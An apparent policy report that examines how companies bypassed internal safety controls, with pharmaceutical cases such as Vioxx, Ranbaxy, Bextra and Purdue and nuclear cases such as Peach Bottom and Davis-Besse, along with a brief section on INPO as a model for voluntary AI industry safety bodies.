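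According to the same documents, the committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. Around the time the trial was ending, Merck also gave him a contract for 12 days of consulting at $5,000 a day. Merck knew about both the shares and the contract, but the patients and their doctors did not. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues were among those who questioned the chair's independence, in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007).

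Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, defended the committee in a published reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). He called the chair distinguished and pointed out that the critics had worked for people suing Merck. Krumholz and his assistants were due to receive about $300,000. Mayer added that a separate panel of independent experts had judged each reported heart problem without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

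The committee also had a scientific reason to hesitate. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it, as aspirin does. This uncertainty mattered less for the patients than for the science, because either way those on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen. But they were also having fewer dangerous bleeds, and reasonable experts could have weighed the two differently. The chair's financial ties do not prove that the decision was wrong or that they influenced it, but because of them nobody can now rule out that he would otherwise have decided differently.

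The committee's membership may have mattered as much as the money. Mayer says it consisted of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, "a fitting line-up" for a trial about stomach injuries. The danger turned out to be to the heart, and the committee had no cardiologist. Reviewers chosen for the harm a company expects may be poorly equipped to judge other harms.

The results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients because Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach injuries. The journal later published a statement of concern. Mayer replied that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001 and that the journal's editor had known of them since that August. If so, two outside checks on Merck, the FDA and the journal's editor, knew of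 the data for more than three years while Vioxx remained on sale.

Another monitoring committee led Merck to withdraw Vioxx on 30 September 2004. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) calls this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history. The committee oversaw a later trial, APPROVe, which compared Vioxx with a placebo in people who had had growths in the colon and found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those on Vioxx. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug about a week later. Because the comparison group took a placebo, the difference could not be attributed to the effects of another drug. Merck won more than two-thirds of the early jury trials, by Mayer's count, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining lawsuits, without admitting fault.

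### Ranbaxy's internal report

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs that sold widely in the United States, concealed an internal investigation's finding that some of its drug data were false. Regulators license a generic drug largely on the manufacturer's own data, which must show that the drug matches the original and stays stable on the shelf. In 2004 the company's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to check whether Ranbaxy's data were genuine.

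According to a 2013 article by the journalist Katherine Eban in *Fortune*, Thakur's team found invented or missing data behind more than 200 products sold in over 40 countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board that October, but Ranbaxy did not report them to the regulators that had relied on the data. Kumar resigned soon afterwards, and Thakur left the following spring. Ranbaxy later acknowledged in its settlement with the Justice Department that outside consultants had also warned it about its factories in 2003 and 2005.

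The fraud came out because Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name in August 2005. The agency inspected the factories in 2006 and blocked imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, admitting that it had sold adulterated drugs and made false statements to the FDA about when it had tested them. The company paid $500 million, including $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, but prosecutors charged no individual. Thakur received about $48.6 million as a whistleblower.

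In 2013, Ranbaxy's management described the offences as past conduct. The Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo had bought control of the company in 2008, and it complained that the sellers had hidden the internal report from it as well. The sellers denied this, but an arbitration tribunal in Singapore sided with Daiichi Sankyo in 2016 and awarded it about $500 million, including interest.

Ranbaxy had people who were able and willing to investigate, and they took their findings to the board, but they had no way to make it act. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposed duty to tell the regulator when management overrules its reviewers would have covered this case. Instead, the FDA learned of the report nearly a year later from someone who had already left his job.

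### Pfizer and Bextra

Pfizer broke drug promotion rules while it was under a corporate integrity agreement that covered promotion. In May 2004, its subsidiary Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to marketing the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses and paid $430 million. Pfizer signed a five-year agreement that required training, monitoring and outside review.

At the time, Pfizer's sales staff were promoting another drug, Bextra, in much the same way. The FDA had approved Bextra for arthritis and menstrual pain in 2001 but had refused to approve it for pain after surgery because of safety concerns. Sales staff promoted it to surgeons anyway, and at higher doses than the FDA had approved. They also exploited a gap in the controls. A company may answer a doctor's unprompted question about an unapproved use, so sales staff made up such questions in doctors' names, and Pfizer sent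 out material in reply.

When the case ended, a federal prosecutor said Pfizer had been breaking these laws while it was in his office settling the Neurontin case. A regional sales manager pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but the government charged no senior executive. Whistleblowers exposed the violations, and six of them shared more than $102 million.

In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, then the largest health fraud settlement in the Justice Department's history. It denied most of the civil claims, which covered three other drugs as well as Bextra. The 2004 agreement had been in force for only about a year when Pfizer withdrew Bextra in April 2005 and the criminal conduct ended, so a defender could say that the agreement had barely had time to work. However, some of the civil claims concerned promotion that allegedly continued into 2008.

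The penalty equalled about two and a half weeks of Pfizer's revenue. The Inspector General's more serious threat was exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, but Pfizer's size protected it. A subsidiary that sold no drugs pleaded guilty and was excluded instead, so patients kept their medicines. Pfizer signed another integrity agreement. This one required its chief compliance officer to report to the chief executive instead of the general counsel, and required senior managers to certify each year that their departments were following the rules.

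### Purdue's programme against diversion

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had a programme to spot doctors who might be supplying addicts or dealers. Sales representatives were supposed to report warning signs, such as queues of patients paying cash, and the legal department could order them to stop visiting the doctor. Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, that this programme was effective.

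In November 2020 the company pleaded guilty to two felonies involving kickbacks and a third, conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the DEA. It admitted that between 2007 and 2017 it had kept marketing opioids to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them. It had also counted their prescriptions in figures it gave the DEA to support a larger manufacturing quota. The programme had therefore produced the right warnings, but the company kept marketing to the prescribers it had been warned about while using the programme's existence to reassure the DEA.

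Purdue had made these promises after an affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. Purdue then spent five years under a corporate integrity agreement, so for half of the period covered by the later plea, it was filing annual compliance reports with the Inspector General. Those reports covered promotion and dealings with doctors, while the DEA was responsible for diversion, so neither agency was necessarily monitoring both.

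The Justice Department valued the 2020 settlement at more than $8 billion, but Purdue was already bankrupt and would pay the government only a small part of that in cash. Purdue accepted responsibility, but members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, denied wrongdoing and paid $225 million to settle civil claims. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a wider settlement of about $7.4 billion with states, local governments and victims, most of it from the Sacklers.

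### Cases from 2025

Recent settlements show that older methods persist. In April 2025 Gilead agreed to pay $202 million over dinners where it paid doctors to talk to other doctors about its HIV drugs. Such events are legal if they teach something, but Gilead admitted that some doctors had repeatedly attended talks on the same subject, often at expensive restaurants. The conduct ended in 2017, about eight years before the public learned of it.

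In January 2025 Pfizer paid about $59.7 million over similar events at Biohaven, a company it had bought in 2022. According to the Justice Department, Pfizer had shut down Biohaven's speaker programme after the purchase. It had good reason to, since it would have been liable for any further offences, but the decision still compares well with its record on Bextra.

In November 2025 Pfizer and its supplier Tris Pharma agreed to pay $41.5 million to settle a claim by Texas that Tris had altered its quality-control tests so that failing batches of a children's ADHD drug would pass. The companies denied wrongdoing.

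### Why the known cases may mislead

When a monitoring committee stops a bad trial or a compliance officer blocks a misleading leaflet, usually no lawsuit or headline follows. Torcetrapib is well known only because so much money depended on it. Companies can therefore fairly argue that a list of scandals overstates how often their controls fail. But the list also omits undiscovered bypasses, which biases it in the opposite direction.

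The number of publicly known bypasses isn't enough to work out how often controls fail, because the share that becomes public is unknown. Suppose companies make 10,000 decisions that need internal review, and 20 bypasses become public. If half of all bypasses become public, there were 40, a failure rate of 0.4 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, there were 2,000, a failure rate of 20 per cent.

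The legal system also affects which bypasses become known. Whistleblowers earn large rewards when a company has cheated a public health programme, so there are many cases about sales practices. A scientist who sees a monitoring committee accept a worrying result without proper scrutiny has no such incentive, unless the committee's decision led someone to bill the government. The shortage of cases like VIGOR is therefore weak evidence that monitoring committees rarely fail.

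Case histories are much better at showing how a control can fail than how often it does. To estimate the rate, someone has to choose which decisions to examine before knowing how they turned out. The FDA's routine inspections come close to this, but they mostly check whether a board keeps proper records. GAO's test, which included Coast, examined the quality of the decisions themselves, but at only three boards. In 2023 GAO urged the health department to find ways to measure whether IRBs protect people, and suggested mock study plans as one option. The department held public meetings with experts in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation although the department had adopted no new measure.

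## How do safety committees work at nuclear plants?

A nuclear plant runs for decades, during which its operator constantly replaces parts, rewrites procedures and discovers faults. Its internal oversight bodies therefore spend most of their time on these changes and faults, whereas a drug company's reviewers mostly judge one trial, batch or leaflet at a time. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant and keeps inspectors permanently on site, but it leaves most decisions to the operator and checks only a sample of them.

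### The layers inside an American plant

Every plant must have a quality assurance programme, whose staff inspect and audit work that affects safety. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets the rules for these programmes. Criterion I, as quoted in NRC slides (2009), requires that quality staff have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are in place. They must also report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

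Suppose a plant has shut down for refuelling, and each extra day costs the owner a million dollars. A quality inspector finds that a welder used the wrong procedure on a safety valve. If the inspector worked for the manager who has to restart the plant on time, that manager could decide the weld was good enough. Criterion I is meant to prevent this. But both still work for the same company, so at some level they answer to the same executive.

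The on-site review committee consists of the plant's own senior staff, such as the heads of operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. It reviews new procedures, proposed changes to equipment and serious faults, and it normally advises the plant manager. Its members know the site well and can meet at short notice, but most of them are also responsible for keeping the plant running.

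An off-site safety review board reads audits, NRC findings and the on-site committee's work, and reports to a senior executive. An industry standard from 1976, which the NRC endorsed, calls for at least five members, with the plant's operating staff in the minority, and for meetings about twice a year. Many boards include experienced people from other companies. Because the board meets so rarely, it is better at noticing a pattern over several months than at stopping a particular decision.

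All of these bodies rely on the corrective action programme, the plant's system for logging and fixing faults. Criterion XVI of Appendix B requires the operator to identify and correct faults promptly. If a fault is significant, the operator must also find its cause, prevent a recurrence and report it to management. Staff may file thousands of reports a year, on anything from a dripping valve to a missing signature, and a screening group decides how serious each one is.

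The operator has to look for a fault's cause only if the group grades the fault as significant. If the group grades a recurring leak as minor each time, workers can clean up after it for years without anyone looking for its source. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, a leak of this kind corroded almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### Who decides whether the regulator must approve a change?

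The NRC could not review every change at every plant, so Section 50.59 of its regulations lets the operator decide whether a change needs a licence amendment from the NRC. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand a list of accidents. A change needs an amendment if it would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or if it meets any of the eight criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

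Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators that power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. The safety analysis assumes that one generator might not start and shows that the other would be enough. The generators' old analogue speed controllers are wearing out, and the engineers want to replace both with digital ones that run the same software. They first ask whether the change affects anything that the safety analysis relies on. If it did not, as with new lights in the car park, the review would end there. The new controllers do affect the analysis, so the engineers work through the criteria.

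| Would the change... | The engineers' answer |
|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent? | No; the generators respond to a power cut and do not cause one |
| make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | No; the new controllers break down less often |
| make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse? | No; the generators start as quickly as before |
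| make the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally worse? | No; if one generator fails, the other is still enough |
| make a new type of accident possible? | No; the report already covers a power cut |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result? | Yes; one software fault could stop both generators |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | No; the limits stay the same |
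| depart from the report's methods of analysis? | No; the calculations stay the same |

One "yes" is enough, so the operator must apply to the NRC. It could avoid applying by buying the second controller from another manufacturer, if the engineers can show that no single fault would disable both. It could also argue that a shared software fault is too unlikely to count. That may be true, but an operator in a hurry has a reason to accept a weak argument.

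If every answer is "no", the plant can make the change. The operator must keep a written evaluation and, at least every 24 months, send the NRC a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation. The NRC may therefore not learn of a mistaken "no" until the new equipment has been running for two years, unless an inspector happens to review that evaluation sooner.

Small changes can also add up. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorses, an increase in an accident's calculated radiation dose is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit. If the current dose is 15 units and the limit is 25, the operator can add 1 unit without asking the NRC. The next change starts from 16, because earlier changes become part of the safety analysis. After ten changes that each use the full tenth, about 35 per cent of the original gap would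 remain. The guidance also sets dose ceilings that would stop some of these sequences earlier.

The NRC's mid-2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more discretion. They could use numerical risk estimates to show that an accident or malfunction had become only minimally more likely. They could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they adopted an acceptable programme for testing their models. Applicants who met certain conditions could choose streamlined quality assurance rules instead of Appendix B. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

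Numerical estimates could make the test less subjective, although the operator would still choose many of the assumptions behind them. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter to the NRC questioning whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. The 50.59 changes were still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order. That rule concerned the use of government test data (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

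### The British safety committee

American operators generally have no duty to tell the NRC when they reject a review committee's advice, but British operators must tell their regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Licence Condition 13 imposes this duty and requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* sets out the condition in full.

The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator. Five must attend each meeting, including an independent member. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed. It expects operators to send the committee their safety cases and their most safety-significant plant changes. The operator must give ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must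 notify ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

The committee cannot veto anything. ONR does not want operators to ask for the committee's approval, because that could undermine its purely advisory role. Senior managers make the decisions and remain responsible for them, so they cannot defend a bad one by saying the committee approved it. But if they reject the committee's advice, they have to justify that to ONR, which can stop the work. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposed duty to report when managers overrule reviewers would work in much the same way.

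The duty covers only "advice". Under ONR's guidance, a comment from the committee counts as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm safety or breach the licence. The operator may reject other comments without notifying anyone, which gives it a reason to treat an awkward warning as something less than advice. ONR can check for this because it receives the committee's minutes.

The committee may also be less independent than it appears. ONR does not count the operator's employees, contractors or consultants as independent, but six of the seven members may be employees. ONR also accepts retired staff as independent members, as long as they are not the only independent members.

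Licence Condition 13 also lets an operator arrange a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, but ONR must approve the procedure in advance, and a full meeting must consider each proposal afterwards. ONR's guidance forbids using this procedure for operational or commercial convenience. The guidance also acknowledges that compliance with the condition does not show that a committee is effective. ONR's inspectors may therefore sit in on meetings, where they can see whether members challenge the people presenting to them.

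### Protecting staff who raise concerns

A committee can act only on problems that someone reports. Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations bars operators and their contractors from punishing employees for reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, refusing to break the rules, or testifying. Prohibited punishment includes dismissal and changes to pay or working conditions. An operator also may not use a settlement or employment contract to stop someone from going to the NRC.

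If an operator breaks this rule, the NRC can fine it or take action against its licence. The NRC cannot restore the employee's job or lost wages, so the employee must seek these through the Labor Department, normally within 180 days. The case can be hard to prove, because a manager can usually find another reason for a bad appraisal. Even if the employee wins, colleagues who watched the dispute may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

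The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to maintain what it calls a safety-conscious work environment. Managers should encourage staff to raise concerns, review each one promptly, deal with the most important first, and tell the person who raised it what they decided. These expectations come from a 1996 policy statement, not a binding rule. Many plants also have an employee concerns office, which takes complaints from people who do not trust their own managers.

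It is difficult to measure whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A fall in the number of reported concerns could mean that the plant has fewer problems or that people have become afraid to report them. Operators therefore also use anonymous surveys and look at how many employees take concerns straight to the NRC.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear companies also share an oversight body. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned from it. By the end of 1979, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants.

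INPO typically sends a team to each plant every two years, including staff on loan from other plants. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the law requires. It then presents its findings to the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that people will speak frankly to its inspectors, but this also means the public cannot put pressure on a badly run plant.

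The pressure comes from other companies instead. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president discussed the ratings at an annual meeting of chief executives, which embarrassed those with poor grades in front of their peers. The book's title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at any plant would hurt every operator.

Poor grades can also cost operators money. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO's findings influence NEIL's premiums. The federal scheme that covers harm to the public gives operators no such incentive, because it charges essentially flat rates. The paper argues that insurers in general can help guarantee a minimum level of safety, but that nobody should expect them to bring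 companies up to the ideal level.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common in the decade after Three Mile Island, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which operated two working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO's advice about the plant. The most detailed source is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's directors in January 1988. The company's chief operating officer forwarded the letter to the NRC with his own reply (Austin 1988). Pate had INPO's reputation to defend, but he attached INPO's reports and letters from previous years.

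In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The inspectors had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *peach bottom chronology* from TMIA, a campaign group. Management responded to these findings so defensively that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it. Pate also met Everett and Austin privately in April 1986, after operators made a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

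The NRC was also concerned. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and described the operations staff as generally complacent. Its chairman met Everett privately that November. That month, INPO raised the plant's grade to 4 because some areas had improved. This gives some support to Austin's claim that the company had worked hard on the problems since 1984 and had seemed to be making progress.

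In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour to management, and when this achieved nothing, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. The NRC chairman later cited widespread inattention among the control room operators and the company's failure to correct it.

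The company then interviewed staff and contractors. At least one said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Others described video games and rubber-band fights, and said that a crew had thrown a quality assurance inspector out of the control room and laughed about it. Criterion I made that inspector independent of cost and schedule pressures, but this helped little when the shift's supervisors condoned the behaviour.

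Philadelphia Electric at first blamed the shutdown on the plant's operators, while INPO and the NRC thought the problem began at headquarters. When INPO raised more criticisms in October 1987, Everett asked why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In his January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He asked the company to send the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's other owners. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin and Everett left the company within months. The NRC did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

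INPO had understood much of the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it had mainly warned the executives it was criticising. The link to the insurer, NEIL, did not solve this either, even though the company had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL its evaluation reports. NEIL was therefore entitled to see the failing grade while the plant was still running. Rees concluded from cases like this that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to punish companies that ignore INPO.

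But the NRC had also spent months warning the company with little effect, and acted only when the engineers told it about the operators' behaviour. Both organisations had inspected the plant repeatedly without discovering how bad things were on some shifts.

After the shutdown, the company planned to put quality inspectors on every shift, bring in outside experts to advise the board, and give its off-site Nuclear Review Board a larger role. Pate accepted that some of this extra review was necessary but thought there was too much of it. He warned that it would weaken the managers responsible for the plant and suggest that executives had no faith in them. His warning deserves attention because he ran a reviewing body himself. However, the engineers who exposed the problem were the kind of outsiders he was worried about.

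### INPO as a model for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied nuclear power and aviation to see what voluntary safety bodies could do for AI. They conclude that such bodies can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they can draw on developers' expertise and resources. Their seven recommendations are mainly for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but they also address two to national regulators, so they do not expect the industry to govern AI alone.

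AI developers may find it harder to cooperate than nuclear operators did. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they did not lose customers by lending an engineer to another utility or telling it about a fault. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a fault in a company's model may reveal how it trained the model. INPO's inspectors could also compare each plant with dozens of similar ones, whereas AI developers have much less experience of which precautions work.

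AI developers may also have less incentive to correct a careless competitor. Nuclear operators had seen an accident at one company's plant damage the whole industry. An AI developer might fear that a rival's accident would lead to strict rules for everyone, but it might also hope to win the rival's customers.

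## When have nuclear operators bypassed their own controls?

The most thoroughly documented American case is the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC, its Inspector General, GAO and the Justice Department all investigated, so outsiders can trace the problem through nearly every layer of the plant's internal review. Shorter accounts of cases in Connecticut, England, France and Tennessee show other ways operators bypassed their controls.

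### The hole at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, FirstEnergy dissolved boric acid in the reactor's cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, ran through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, most of them to guide the control rods. In March 2002, a contractor was repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. The steel around it should have held it in place. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, boric acid leaking through the crack had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside the nozzle, through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel and down to a thin stainless steel lining.

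Where the Davis-Besse reactor's lid had degraded, only its lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch of metal, according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

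FirstEnergy's engineers knew that boric acid could corrode steel, but they assumed that water leaking onto such a hot lid would turn to steam and leave dry crystals, which do little damage. The acid can stay wet under a crust of crystals, however, and tests had shown that wet acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year.

### Six years of warnings

Every two years, when the reactor closed for refuelling, engineers pushed a camera through small holes around the edge of the lid. The 1996 film shows a light dusting of boric acid with a few rust-coloured patches. Pure boric acid is white, so the colour was a sign of rusting steel. In 1998 more of the acid was red or brown. In 2000 the people filming talked of "mountains" of it, and the camera got stuck. Each time, FirstEnergy restarted the reactor with acid still on the lid.

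Signs also appeared elsewhere in the building. The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but GAO found that staff cleaned acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month but sometimes lasted only a day. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in the filters that was so fine it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

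FirstEnergy responded mostly by managing the symptoms. It made cleaning the coolers routine, brought in extra air filters, and moved the monitors' sampling points. The monitors were there partly to detect leaks, and a rule could force a shutdown when clogged ones went out of service. FirstEnergy asked the NRC to relax that rule, and the NRC agreed.

The company also had an innocent explanation. Leakage from unknown sources had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8, and in 1999 engineers traced much of it to a relief valve. After they repaired the valve, the rate fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25, but few people pursued the rest. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute from unknown sources but none from the vessel itself. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the general limit, so the plant could break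 the stricter rule while its measured leakage stayed well within the general one.

### Where each layer could have stopped it

The plant's corrosion procedure required engineers to remove the acid and check the steel underneath, and they often did neither. In 1996 an engineer reported that the camera could reach only 50 to 60 per cent of the lid, and that it was hard to tell whether the acid came from a nozzle. The report stayed open in the corrective action programme for nearly three years. Staff closed it partly because they assumed dry acid was harmless.

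Larger openings would have let the engineers see and clean the whole lid. The engineers first proposed the openings in 1990, but the company cancelled the work in 1992, reasoning that its cameras and cleaning were good enough. Engineers proposed them again in 1994. The committees that chose the work for each shutdown then deferred the openings at least 11 times, reasoning that safety did not require them and that some similar plants did not have them. The NRC task force thought cost was the main reason.

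In 2000 managers approved washing the reactor's lid with hot water under pressure. The equipment was removed after one day, before anyone consulted the engineer leading the work. The lid went back on the reactor on schedule, and some managers knew that acid remained on it. A senior manager had watched the film of the lid before the cleaning but was not involved after approving the use of water.

The quality assurance department should have been the independent check, since federal rules protect its staff from pressure over cost and schedule. Its audit of the 2000 shutdown praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid thoroughly. But the auditors relied on a written report and did not inspect the lid, observe the cleaning or watch the films.

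The plant also had an Independent Safety Engineering Group, set up after an equipment failure in 1985. In 1999 the group reviewed the response to the leakage and called it appropriate overall, but noted that nobody had really taken charge of the leakage procedure. No improvement seems to have followed. The plant disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality department. In 2001 the off-site Nuclear Review Board observed that an active leak was fouling the coolers, which the staff already knew. The plant also had an ombudsman to handle employees' concerns, but the task force learned of a concern about the 2000 cleaning that the ombudsman should have handled and found no record of it in the ombudsman's files.

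Training also failed. In 1998 boric acid corroded three nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely, and the NRC cited the company for it. FirstEnergy responded with a one-hour course, which explained that red or brown acid meant steel was corroding and had a test question on it. Some of the people who took the course worked on the lid in 2000 and did not recognise the sign. In May 2001, when the cavity was probably already growing, a Davis-Besse engineer ended an industry workshop talk on the lessons of the valve with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!"

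Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123, so fewer people were available to notice problems. Engineers who reported a problem often had to solve it themselves, which gave them a reason not to report it.

Up to this point most of the bypass was drift, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The many layers of review offered less protection than they seemed to. If six reviewers each miss a fault one time in ten, and they judge independently, all six will miss it only one time in a million. But at Davis-Besse several of the later reviewers relied on what the engineers had written, so they were likely to repeat the engineers' mistake.

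### The postponed inspection

In 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around its nozzles instead of along them. Cracks like these are more dangerous because they can make a nozzle snap off and shoot out of the lid. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect them by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Ten reactors met the deadline, and an eleventh received 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, although inspections had found cracks in all six other reactors of the same make.

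In November, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. According to the NRC Inspector General's December 2002 report, reprinted in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013), FirstEnergy argued against an early shutdown partly for reasons unrelated to the condition of the lid. The company cited the cost of a second shutdown, the region's winter electricity supply, the shortage of specialist inspectors and the extra radiation those inspectors would receive.

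The two sides settled on 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official called such measures "window dressing", because lowering the temperature slightly would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

The NRC had put the chance of a nozzle breaking off at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370. It multiplied the two to get a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. GAO's consultants found this too low, mainly because the calculation ignored corrosion, but even that estimate was above the level of risk that the NRC generally accepted.

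The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman rejected this on behalf of the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about running the plant until February. The cracks also turned out to be of the size and type the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity. He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's promises. GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. The NRC also objected to GAO's draft report, saying it was not balanced (NRC, 2004).

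Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff had made their judgement using false information about FirstEnergy's past inspections. If they had known how little of the lid anyone had properly examined, they might have insisted on the December date.

The NRC had also missed the earlier warnings. It rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years the lid was corroding, and its regional office was busy with plants it was more worried about. Inspectors knew about the clogged filters, which one report called a "distraction to plant personnel." The task force found that the senior resident inspector learned of acid on the lid at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not tell a supervisor or follow up. That year the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

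### Penalties, and what lasted

FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters in 2001 defending its past inspections. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to keep the plant running. Prosecutors agreed to defer charges in return for $28 million in fines and community projects. The NRC had already fined the company $5.45 million, which the agency called the largest fine in its history (NRC, 2006). FirstEnergy could not pass either sum on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

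The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy gained by delaying the inspection. A penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to be caught. The two-year shutdown caused by the corrosion was a much stronger deterrent, since it cost about $640 million, compared with $60 million for an ordinary refuelling.

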